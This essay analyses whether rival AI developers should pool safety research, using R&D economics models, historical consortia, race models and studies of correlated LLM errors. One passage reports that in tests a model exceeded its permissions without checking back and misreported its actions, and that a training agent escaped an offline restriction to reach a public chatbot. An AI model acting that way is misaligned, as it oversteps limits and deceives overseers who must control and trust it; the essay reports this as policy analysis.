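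Supporters of the rewrite also argue that the old promise had side effects. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because reaching one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had never been fully binding, because it had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

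Whether developers compete on a safeguard seems to depend a good deal on its cost. Anthropic introduced its protections against people with modest resources seeking help with chemical and biological weapons at what it calls "reasonable costs", and some rivals adopted similar classifiers. Anthropic doubts that it could meet the next levels alone. It gives the example of security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, which the research organisation RAND considers currently impossible. Developers can therefore push each other to adopt affordable safeguards and still back out of a promise that might cost them months of sales.

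The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. This evidence covers more companies than Axios's report on loosened safeguards, which rests mainly on Anthropic's rewrite. However, a company can weaken a pledge without weakening the tests it runs before a release.

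### Why OpenAI held back a model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had reason to fear losing customers, regulatory action and lawsuits, and its managers may simply have thought it was wrong to release the model. The motive matters because pooling safety research would weaken only the fear of losing customers.

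The faults suggest that OpenAI was concerned about its customers. In tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking back, and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. OpenAI had planned to build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, whose users would have been the first to suffer. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying there was "a trade-off". The model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

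The pause that OpenAI had announced three days earlier is harder to attribute to customers. On 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had further precautions in place, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. No customer was using the model involved, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

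Fear of the government plausibly explains both decisions. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request. Officials had also told Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models. A company that expects officials to block an unsafe release loses less by withdrawing it first. Liability could have mattered too, since OpenAI already faced wrongful-death claims over its chatbots, and an experimental model had accessed an Australian health database.

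It is harder for outsiders to tell whether developers act out of conviction. In 2023, a Future of Life Institute open letter calling for a six-month pause in training drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory stopped (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Three years later, OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals. Its executives may have become more worried, but by then they also had serious incidents to explain.

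A developer would show its conviction more clearly by holding back a profitable model that mainly endangered outsiders, before any government asked it to. Anthropic came close when it limited Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, because the main fear was that the model would help people break into others' systems. But that decision also brought the company publicity and valuable partners.

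*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies cited the pauses while calling for stricter rules. Such rules would also bind their rivals.

### When competition rewards a safeguard

Competition rewards a safeguard only if buyers notice it and care about the people it protects. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer c for each customer. It prevents harm of b to the customer and o to outsiders. Customers notice a share v of the benefit to themselves and will pay that much for it. Lawsuits, fines and customers' concern for others make the developer bear a share k of the harm to outsiders. A developer that cares only about profit adds the safeguard if

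v × b + k × o > c

Society gains from it if b + o > c. The table applies the rule to three safeguards that each cost $10 per customer.

| Safeguard | Harm to the customer prevented | Harm to outsiders prevented | When a developer would add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching invented accounting entries | $30 | $0 | If customers notice more than a third of the benefit |
| Catching secret intrusions into other people's servers | $8 | $40 | If customers notice all their benefit and the developer bears more than 5% of outsiders' harm |
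| Refusing to help hackers | $0 | $100 | If the developer bears more than 10% of outsiders' harm |

Better information solves only the first problem. The third safeguard does the most good, but a customer who understands it may still not pay for it. Refusals can even annoy customers, because a model that refuses to help hackers will sometimes refuse a legitimate security team. If these mistaken refusals cost the average customer $5, the developer would add the safeguard only if it bore more than 15% of the harm to outsiders.

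Stronger competition can make this worse. A developer that believes in the third safeguard can charge enough to pay for it if it has no close rival. If a rival sells a similar model at cost, the developer has to charge $10 more for something its customers don't value, and may lose them.

Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposed supervised standards under which the market would reward companies that exceeded the minimum. That can work for the first safeguard if the standard makes quality visible. For the third, someone would have to create the reward. A government could do so, for instance, by buying only from developers with strong protections against misuse.

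### Vehicle inspections, hospitals and car crashes

Vehicle emissions testing suggests that competition can weaken a safeguard when customers don't want it. In many American states, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want their cars to pass, while the pollution mostly harms other people. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

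The study is observational, so garages in busy areas might differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But the lost customers suggest a mechanism, since a driver with another garage nearby can easily go elsewhere next time. Limits on test prices also made leniency one of the few ways to compete. AI developers can cut prices instead, though customers who want a model with fewer restrictions can also choose among several. The same pressure could affect the auditors that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would certify, if each developer could choose which one to use.

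Hospitals in England are a more encouraging case. In 2006 the National Health Service gave patients a choice of hospital and information about quality, while the government fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals could compete for patients on quality but not on price. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared about 160 hospitals facing different levels of competition, before and after the change. A 10% lower index of market concentration was associated with a fall of about 2.9% in deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, and spending did not rise.

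Heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital, so the researchers used their death rate as a sign of how well a hospital was run overall. Critics doubt that competition for planned operations would affect emergency care so quickly. But if the finding is right, patients who chose where to have planned operations also helped heart-attack patients, because both groups relied on the same managers and staff. Similarly, an AI developer that builds a better deception detector for its customers might also protect people who aren't customers.

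The health service had also tried competition in the 1990s, with different results. Hospitals then competed for contracts partly on price, and nobody published their death rates. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that waiting times fell where competition was stronger, but more heart-attack patients died. The health authorities buying care could see waiting times more easily than death rates. AI customers can likewise see a model's speed and price at once but may not notice for months that it invents some of its results.

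Ratings can correct this, but companies may improve only what the raters test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, began rating how well cars protect the driver when a front corner hits an obstacle. Manufacturers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating for the driver's side, and only one performed equally well. It then began rating the passenger side too. Gray Swan's private questions make it harder to train a model for a particular test, but a developer can still neglect any danger the tracker doesn't cover.

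Even accurate ratings of how well a car protects its passengers don't measure the danger it poses to people in other cars. *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (White, 2004) found that for each fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving others occurred.

Safety ratings can cover harm to people other than the buyer. Europe's car safety programme, for example, tests how badly a car would injure a pedestrian. Gray Swan similarly measures how easily attackers can get help with chemical weapons from AI models. In its tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed against 1.4% of single attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's against 5.7%. A bank choosing an agent to reconcile its accounts has little reason to pay more for a lower failure rate, but a government could require one in its own contracts.

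## Whether sharing results makes each developer do less research

A developer that has to share its safety findings with its rivals may do less research, because the findings no longer give it an advantage over them. But if the developers also set their research budgets together, they may do more, because they can consider what a finding is worth to all of them. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s. They have mainly concluded that setting budgets together increases research when one firm's research raises its rival's profit, and reduces it when the research mainly takes customers from the rival.

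Sharing results is a separate decision from setting budgets jointly. Three developers could share everything they learn about deception while each decides alone how much to spend. They could also agree on their budgets and keep their findings secret, which is much worse for safety.

### A model of two rival developers

The standard model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, in which research lowers the cost of making a product. Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) point out in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* that economists can treat research that improves a product the same way, because a better product delivers the same service to the customer for less. Safety quality can therefore take the place of lower costs in the model.

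Two developers first choose how much safety research to do, and then how much of their product to sell. The model uses these symbols:

- s is a developer's own research, measured by how much safety it adds to that developer's product, and r is the same for its rival.
- β is the share of each developer's research that reaches the other, from 0 (secrecy) to 1 (full sharing).
- γ sets the cost of research, which is γs²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last.
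- A is what the keenest buyer would pay above the cost of production if nobody did any safety research.
- b is how far the price falls for each extra unit that the two developers sell.

A developer's safety quality is s + βr, and each unit of it raises what buyers will pay by one. Once both developers have done their research, each sells

[A + (2 − β)s + (2β − 1)r] ÷ 3b

and earns b times the square of that amount, minus its research costs.

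In this market, a developer's sales depend on twice its own safety quality minus its rival's. The rival's research adds β to the developer's quality and 1 to the rival's, so the net effect is 2β − 1. The rival's research therefore reduces the developer's sales if β is below one half and increases them if β is above one half, because the developer then learns enough from it to outweigh the rival's improvement.

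A developer that sets its own budget considers only its own profit and chooses

s = A(2 − β) ÷ [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If the developers set their budgets jointly, each also counts the effect on the other. Adding 2β − 1 to 2 − β gives 1 + β, so the solution becomes

s = A(1 + β) ÷ [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Joint budgets lead to more research only if 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, which again means β is more than one half.

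### Four ways to organise the research

Suppose A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 4. With little sharing, β is 0.2, which might be what rivals learn anyway from published papers and staff who change jobs. With full sharing, β is 1. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

| Arrangement | Each developer's own research | Safety quality of each product | Profit of each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
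| Little sharing, separate budgets | 1.14 | 1.36 | 11.8 |
| Full sharing, separate budgets | 0.63 | 1.25 | 13.3 |
| Little sharing, joint budgets | 0.72 | 0.87 | 12.1 |
| Full sharing, joint budgets | 1.43 | 2.86 | 14.3 |

When developers share few results and budget separately, each does a fair amount of research because it keeps most of the benefit, which helps it win customers.

Full sharing with separate budgets cuts each developer's research by almost half. A finding improves the rival's product as much as the developer's own, so it wins no customers from the rival. The developer benefits only because buyers will pay more for both products. Safety quality falls only slightly, because each developer receives all of the other's findings, which makes up for most of the lost research. In this model, safety quality is exactly the same as under complete secrecy, where each developer would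 do twice as much research as under full sharing but receive none of the other's findings.

The result is worst when developers set research budgets jointly but share little of what they find. As in the merger models, they cut back on research that mainly takes customers from each other, even though, unlike merged firms, they still compete for sales.

With full sharing and joint budgets, the developers cannot win customers from each other through safety, but they count the benefit to both products when they decide what to spend. Safety quality is more than twice as high as in any other arrangement, but it is still below 10, the best level with full sharing by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's standard, which counts only the benefits to buyers and firms.

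Developers' enthusiasm for pooling is poor evidence that it improves safety, because pooling can raise their profits while making their products less safe. When developers keep separate budgets, moving from little to full sharing raises each one's profit by about 13%, mostly because each spends less on research, and both products become slightly less safe. Joint budgets with little sharing also raise profits, but make the products much less safe.

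In a correction published under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) list what tends to make β large. General research early in a field spreads more easily than work on a specific application, and findings are easier to reuse if the firms' products are alike. β also depends on the terms of an agreement, and fully integrating the laboratories would bring it to 1. Work on how deception arises in models might therefore have a high β even without a pool, while a filter built around one company's product would have a low one. Nobody appears to have measured β for AI safety research, so it isn't clear whether developers are now above or below one half.

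### When the teams' work overlaps

The model adds the two developers' findings together. This assumes that their research doesn't overlap, as Sakakibara (1999) explains of a similar model in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*. In the example, two teams that each spend 2 and share everything raise safety quality by 2, but a single team spending 4 would raise it by only 1.41. That is plausible if the teams use different methods, but much less so if both are building the same detector. Amir (1998), in *Modelling Imperfectly Appropriable R&D via Spillovers*, argued that the model is invalid when spillovers are large, as they are under full sharing.

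In the main alternative, firms share the effect of their spending instead of adding up separate discoveries. Two teams that share everything then achieve only what one team could with their combined budget. With the same numbers as before, ordinary competition, with little sharing and separate budgets, gives a safety quality of 1.11. Full sharing with separate budgets cuts that to 0.59, which is now worse than the 0.71 from little sharing with joint budgets. Full sharing with joint budgets is still best, at 1.25, but only slightly better than ordinary competition.

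Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) reached similar conclusions in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*. They found that firms that share results but set their own budgets improve their technology less and charge higher prices than firms that work independently. Consumers do best when firms share results and decide on research together. The two models differ on how bad full sharing is when firms set separate budgets, but in both it leads to less safety than little sharing does.

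This matters for AI because agreeing to share findings is easier than agreeing on a budget. A pool that requires members to share their results but lets each decide what to contribute would be the arrangement under which both models predict less research. Warnings about jailbreaks are a partial exception, since developers often find jailbreaks while testing their own products, which they would do anyway.

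A single research programme for the whole industry isn't always best. In *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, Kamien and Zang (1993) showed that, under some conditions, prices are lower when an industry splits into two rival research ventures than when it forms one. Six developers could similarly form two groups of three, with each group sharing everything among its members. Each group would then have a reason to find a better detector before the other did.

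### When one developer's accident damages all

Serious accidents may be an exception to the assumption, used so far, that a developer gains when its rival's product is less safe. If one developer's agent empties a bank's accounts, other banks may stop using agents from any developer, and a government may restrict all agents. Each developer then has a reason to want its rivals' products to be safe.

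Suppose that a share m of the effect of one developer's safety quality on what buyers will pay also carries over to its rival. Joint budgets then increase research if

β > (1 − 2m) ÷ (2 − m)

If m is 0, β must be more than one half, as before. If m is 0.2, β only has to be more than about one third. If m is more than one half, joint budgets increase research even if the developers share nothing, because preventing an accident at one company protects the other's sales.

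| Arrangement | Safety quality if accidents hurt only the developer responsible | Safety quality if half the effect carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Little sharing, separate budgets | 1.36 | 1.18 |
| Full sharing, separate budgets | 1.25 | 2.22 |
| Little sharing, joint budgets | 0.87 | 1.46 |
| Full sharing, joint budgets | 2.86 | 6.67 |

Some of the increases in the last column occur only because an accident now does more total damage. But the ranking also changes. Full sharing is now better than little sharing even if the budgets stay separate, and joint budgets are always better than separate ones.

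However, a shared reputation weakens ordinary competition on safety. A safer developer wins fewer customers from its rival because its good record makes the rival look safer too. Developers therefore have a reason to help each other, but each also has a reason to leave the safety research to others.

How much one developer's failure hurts the others depends partly on whether buyers can tell developers apart. Public tests of individual models, such as Gray Swan's, let a bank drop the worst product without giving up agents altogether. This increases the reward for being the safest developer, but gives developers less reason to help a careless competitor.

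Neither version helps much with safety that buyers don't value. If buyers noticed only a tenth of the improvement, and one developer's accidents didn't hurt the others, the best arrangement in the original model would produce a safety quality of 0.22 instead of 2.86. Joint budgets would still be better than separate ones under full sharing, but developers would have little reason to spend anything. Shared reputation can give them a reason to prevent some harm to outsiders, because an intrusion into an outsider's network may bring restrictions on every developer, even if no customer was hurt.

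### Learning from a rival takes research of its own

In the models above, developers can use a shared finding as soon as they receive it. In practice, a developer with no deception team might not understand another company's detector well enough to adapt it. Economists call the ability to understand and use outside research absorptive capacity. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, report strong evidence that a firm's own research increases this capacity.

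This gives pool members a reason to keep their own teams. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do both joint and separate research. In its model, each kind makes the other more productive, and joint work makes up 20% to 80% of the total. The earlier models can't show this effect because they allow only one kind of research.

Sakakibara expected the incentive to do research to be stronger if a pool's members know different things. She tested this on 267 Japanese firms over 13 years, using their membership of government-sponsored research consortia. Firms that joined consortia with technologically diverse members increased their research spending, while those that joined similar firms were more likely to cut it. The leading AI developers train similar models with similar methods, so on this evidence a pool of those developers alone is more likely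 to reduce spending than one that also includes other kinds of members, such as security companies and hospitals.

Similar firms duplicate the most work, so they may be able to do less research without learning less. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to measure what the consortia produced.

### Evidence from Japanese consortia

Branstetter and Sakakibara used patents to do this. They collected data on consortia that the Japanese government sponsored from 1980 to 1992, about 145 of which had enough information to use. For each one, they counted its members' patents in the technologies it worked on, before, during and after the project. They compared these with the patents of similar firms that hadn't joined, so that a general boom in a technology wouldn't look like an effect of the consortium.

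Members did better than the other firms. The simplest comparisons suggested a large gain, but it shrank to about 5% when the researchers also allowed for lasting differences between firms and counted patents granted in the United States, where Japanese firms tended to patent their most promising ideas. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997), an earlier study, found that participating firms often spent more on research and also got more out of it.

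The 2002 study also looked at which consortia worked best. It measured how close members' technologies were, using the same patent comparison that Bloom and his co-authors later used. In the strictest test, a 0.1 rise in closeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, went with about 11% more American patents. Consortia also did better when they worked on basic research. Members that competed in more of the same markets seemed to do worse, as the theory predicts, but this result wasn't statistically reliable. Spending made surprisingly little difference, although the data on it were poor.

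Like the firms in the successful consortia, AI developers are close in technology, so they should learn a lot from each other, but unlike those firms, they sell to the same customers. The Japanese government often brought together firms that weren't direct rivals, and it subsidised the research. Its consortia achieved a small gain, and a private pool of direct rivals may achieve less.

Another problem, Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect, is that firms waited until a project had ended before patenting their best ideas, so that they could own them. Before 1990, many of the patents from joint research belonged to the consortium instead of the firm that made the discovery. Members' lead over outsiders in patents levelled off or fell between the fourth and eighth years after a project began, when many projects were ending, and then grew sharply. They also suggest that firms may simply have needed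 time to develop what they had learned.

A safety pool that requires members to share everything could create the same temptation. A developer close to finding a better deception detector might delay the last few experiments until the agreement expired. Unlike a delay to a product improvement, which is a commercial matter, a year's delay to a detector could mean another year of avoidable accidents. That is another reason to let members keep what they discover on their own, as long as the agreement makes clear which research counts as separate.

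### SEMATECH and the spending of chipmakers

The best-known American case is SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American semiconductor companies formed in 1987 to improve chip manufacturing. The government paid about half of the consortium's annual budget of roughly $200 million. Members contributed 1% of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and could still do their own research.

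Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether members then spent less on research. They had 689 annual observations on 71 firms, including six of the 14 members, between 1970 and 1993. They compared research spending as a share of sales, allowing for each firm's usual level, its age, its spending in the previous year and industry-wide changes.

Irwin and Klenow estimated that the consortium reduced its members' research spending by about 1.4% of their sales. That was roughly $300 million a year, or 9% of all research spending by firms in the sample. Members' research spending still rose, from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but other firms' spending rose much faster, from 7.4% to 11.3%.

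Irwin and Klenow concluded that the consortium had mainly saved members from repeating each other's work. A calculation based on their method shows how easily this could happen. If 14 equal members each contribute 1% of sales and the government matches the total, the joint budget is 28% of one member's sales. A member could then cut its total spending, including its contribution, by 1.4% of sales and still know as much as before if less than a tenth of the joint research replaced work it would have done itself.

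Members may instead have spent less because they no longer feared falling behind each other, in which case they would have learned less. The study's results on productivity were too imprecise to show which explanation is right. Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 companies directly, but only five replied. Three said SEMATECH hadn't changed their research budgets, and two said it had let them spend less by making research more efficient.

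The estimate is also doubtful. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results. One reported reduction of 1.04% of sales should have been about 0.01%. Twelve of the 71 firms didn't make or design semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data, some methods still showed a reduction, but with very large margins of error. Under a stricter method, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant.

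Flamm and Wang also explain that sharing can increase research when joint work makes separate projects worthwhile instead of replacing them. Suppose two developers each need $30 million of preliminary work before they can spend $20 million on their own deception detectors, and each detector would earn $40 million. Alone, each developer would have to spend $50 million, so neither would start. If they split the preliminary work, each would spend $35 million and both projects would go ahead.

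SEMATECH's rules avoided the worst arrangement in the models because members had to pay to share in the results, but members still struggled to agree on what to pay for. Three companies had left by early 1993, complaining that the consortium had moved from developing manufacturing processes towards giving money to equipment makers. The remaining members kept funding it after the government's contributions ended in 1996, which suggests that they found it useful, though this is weaker evidence of its effect on anyone else.

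### Whether joint research leads to joint prices

Another assumption in the models is that developers keep competing for customers. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin considered what happens if they stop. In the example with full sharing and joint budgets, two developers that also agreed on how much to sell would do more safety research because they would keep more of the reward, and safety quality would rise from 2.86 to 3.33. But buyers would still be worse off, because the developers would sell 22% less and the gap between price and production cost would grow by more than half.

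Bystanders might see this differently, because fewer, safer agents would probably cause fewer intrusions into their networks. Evidence of higher prices therefore wouldn't by itself prove that a pool had reduced safety. Collusion still wouldn't be a good safety policy, since a tax or a safety requirement could reduce the same harm without letting developers profit from higher prices.

Joint research can make collusion easier. Regular meetings give rivals a chance to discuss prices. If a member breaks an agreement to keep prices high, the others can cut off its access to the shared laboratory. Firms that use the same methods also tend to have similar costs, which makes it easier to agree on a price. In AI, safety discussions may reveal when a rival's model will be ready for release.

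*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* tests for collusion using a change in American enforcement. In 1993 the Justice Department began offering more generous leniency to companies that confessed to taking part in a cartel, which made cartels riskier but didn't change the value of joint research. Firms then became less likely to join research ventures, as one would expect if some had been using them to collude. The evidence is indirect because it covers which firms joined, not the prices they charged.

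### When better safety knowledge leads to more risk

Even if pooling produces more safety research, the products may not become safer by the same amount. A developer that knows how to limit the damage from an accident may decide that the risk of moving faster is acceptable.

One way to work this out is to use the race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Felstead cites for its result on hostility between teams. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of precaution. When hostility is at its highest, each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

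Suppose two teams each have a random capability between 0 and 1.5, which neither team knows in advance. If both take the same precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning, and a team that adds a little more precaution lowers its chance by two-thirds of the amount added. A team that chooses its precaution level, s, to maximise its chance of winning safely therefore stops when ½ = ⅔s, or at 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster.

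Now suppose the teams share new safety knowledge. It might make the same conduct half as dangerous, for example by giving teams a better way to contain a misbehaving model. Or it might halve how much a precaution slows a team down, for example by replacing weeks of manual work with an automatic test.

| What both teams learn | Precaution each team takes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.75 | 25% |
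| How to make any conduct half as dangerous | 0 | 50% |
| How to take precautions at half the cost in speed | 1 | 0% |
| Both | 0.5 | 25% |

In this example, knowledge that makes carelessness less dangerous doubles the risk, because both teams stop taking precautions for fear of losing the race. Knowledge that makes precautions easier to take eliminates the risk. If the teams gain both kinds of knowledge, the effects cancel out.

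The same distinction applies to the earlier example based on Askell and colleagues' model. In that example, a detector encouraged developers to take care by making precautions easier to take. A detector that mainly protected developers that rushed would discourage them from taking care.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the winner takes everything and that neither team cares whether it loses to a rival or to a disaster. Real developers share a market, can make good profits in second place, and may lose customers or face lawsuits after an accident. If accidents are costly enough to a developer, it may keep most of its precautions when its methods improve, and the risk will fall. The race model describes a possible danger, and its percentages aren't forecasts.

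Whether shared knowledge has the harmful effect also depends on how developers use it. A deception detector makes precautions quicker if it replaces slower tests, but it may encourage carelessness if a developer treats it as permission to give its agents access to more systems. A common minimum level of precaution would limit the second effect. If both teams in the example had to keep their precautions at 0.75 after learning how to halve the danger, the chance of disaster would fall to 12.5% instead of rising to 50%.

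## Whether pooled research leaves every developer with the same weaknesses

Pooling safety research can cause correlated failures, in which several developers' systems share a weakness and fail in the same circumstances. For example, if a pool backs a single method of detecting deception and every developer relies on the same detector, a model that can evade it at one company can evade it at all of them. Another pool might spend the same amount on trying several methods and get very different protection. Anything else that leads developers to work alike can also cause correlated failures.

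### Why several attempts can be better than one

The economist Richard Nelson studied a similar problem for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells an example from Nelson's 1961 paper. The Air Force wants a new fighter, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each has a 40% chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the project costs $90 million and takes 58 months on average. With two, the Air Force can choose the better design, and the averages fall to $88 million and 50.8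 months. A third raises the average cost slightly but brings the aircraft into service about four months sooner.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper option, which is to build one prototype and start another only if the first is unsatisfactory. Trying up to three designs this way costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. He also describes the wartime effort to produce material for an atomic bomb, which began with five methods. One of the two that looked best in December 1941 proved unworkable, and the ranking of the methods changed several times before 1943.

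Competition doesn't necessarily produce the right variety of research methods. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argue that "parallelism need not imply waste", unless a single large project has big enough advantages of scale. But they also find that rivals choose methods that are too similar when the winner takes most of the reward. If a firm tries an unusual method and fails, its rival is more likely to succeed than if both had used similar methods, which benefits society but not the firm.

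A pool could correct this by giving each member a different method to try. It could also make things worse, since *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) finds that a merger reduces both the variety of research projects and the duplication among them. Both results can be true, because rivals may try too few methods and a merged firm even fewer. The European Commission was concerned about this loss of variety when it worried that Dow and DuPont would abandon lines of research.

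### How many unprotected developers it takes

In the earlier example, three developers use independent methods, each with a 30% chance of producing a working deception detector. The chance that all three end up with a detector is 65.7% if they share whatever works, but only 2.7% if they keep their results secret.

One merged programme protects either everyone or nobody, so it needs more than a 65.7% chance of success to do better. Putting three times as much money into one method might achieve that if the method mainly lacked computing power, but not if the idea behind it was wrong. The programme could also try the three methods one after another. If each took a year, it would spend 27% less on average than running all three at once, but it would have only a 30% chance of having a detector after the first year. Much of the harm from waiting would fall on people outside the companies.

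Whether a merged programme is better than secrecy depends on how many unprotected developers it takes to cause a disaster. One may be enough if its model can disable a power grid. In other cases, one protected developer may be able to prevent the disaster, for example if customers can use its model to check the other models. The table gives the chance of disaster if all three models are deceptive.

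| Unprotected developers needed for a disaster | Separate methods, kept secret | Separate methods, successes shared | One merged programme with a 30% chance | Chance of success at which merging beats secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 97.3% | 34.3% | 70% | Above 2.7% |
| Two | 78.4% | 34.3% | 70% | Above 21.6% |
| All three | 34.3% | 34.3% | 70% | Above 65.7% |

If one unprotected developer is enough to cause harm, even a mediocre merged programme is safer than secrecy, because secrecy almost always leaves at least one developer unprotected. If harm occurs only when all three are unprotected, the same programme is twice as dangerous as secrecy. Keeping separate methods and sharing the successes is best, or equal best, in every row.

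That ranking assumes sharing doesn't reduce how much research anyone does. Suppose developers that have to share their results do less research, and each method's chance of success falls from 30% to 20%. The chance of disaster with sharing then rises to 51.2% in every row. That is still lower than with secrecy in the first two rows, but higher in the third.

### When the methods are already alike

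The example also assumes that the three methods have nothing in common. Dasgupta and Maskin give a formula for two methods that may share weaknesses. If each has a chance p of success, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

chance that both succeed = (1 − ρ) × p² + ρ × p

This is the same as assuming that the methods succeed or fail together a share ρ of the time and are independent otherwise. Extending that assumption to the three developers gives these results.

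| Correlation between methods | All three protected if results are secret | All three protected if successes are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| 0.5 | 16.4% | 47.9% |
| 0.8 | 24.5% | 37.1% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

Sharing helps most when developers' methods differ, because each then has something the others lack. The loss from merging also shrinks as methods become more alike. At a correlation of 0.8, a merged programme needs only a 37.1% chance of success to match three separate ones. So if AI developers already work in much the same way, both the risks and the benefits of pooling are smaller.

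Pooling can also change the correlation. If regular meetings raised it from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of finding any detector would fall by almost 11 percentage points, even if no team closed.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied it in 2021, using hiring as an example, and found that it can harm the firms involved. Researchers have since studied whether models from different companies really differ.

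*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

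The researchers also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to select a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. However, some of the rejected applicants may simply have been unsuitable.

More recent studies have also found strong similarities. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that when they got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A safety pool could likewise adopt the method most members favour and drop the one that works.

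Forecasting gives another measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. For n forecasters with an average correlation of ρ,

equivalent number of independent forecasters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

By this formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a single model were worth about 1.4.

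Choosing dissimilar models reduces shared mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how alike 38 models were by compressing their written answers together, since text with shared patterns compresses better. They compared the models' mistakes on ten other sets of questions. On a scale where 0 means the overlap expected by chance, the overlap in mistakes was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of two models' answers made almost no difference. Two detectors could therefore give different explanations and still miss the same lies.

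The main objection to these figures is that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed one of Kim and colleagues' data sets, allowing for each question's difficulty. Much of the correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they showed that this method can also hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed alike, because any question they all got wrong counted as difficult. The similarity appeared once other companies' models were added. They couldn't tell whether the shared failures came from hard questions or from real similarity between the models.

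It matters for policy whether the models shared a flaw or faced a hard problem, because keeping research teams apart won't help if every method they could try would fail. The distinction makes no difference to someone harmed by the failure.

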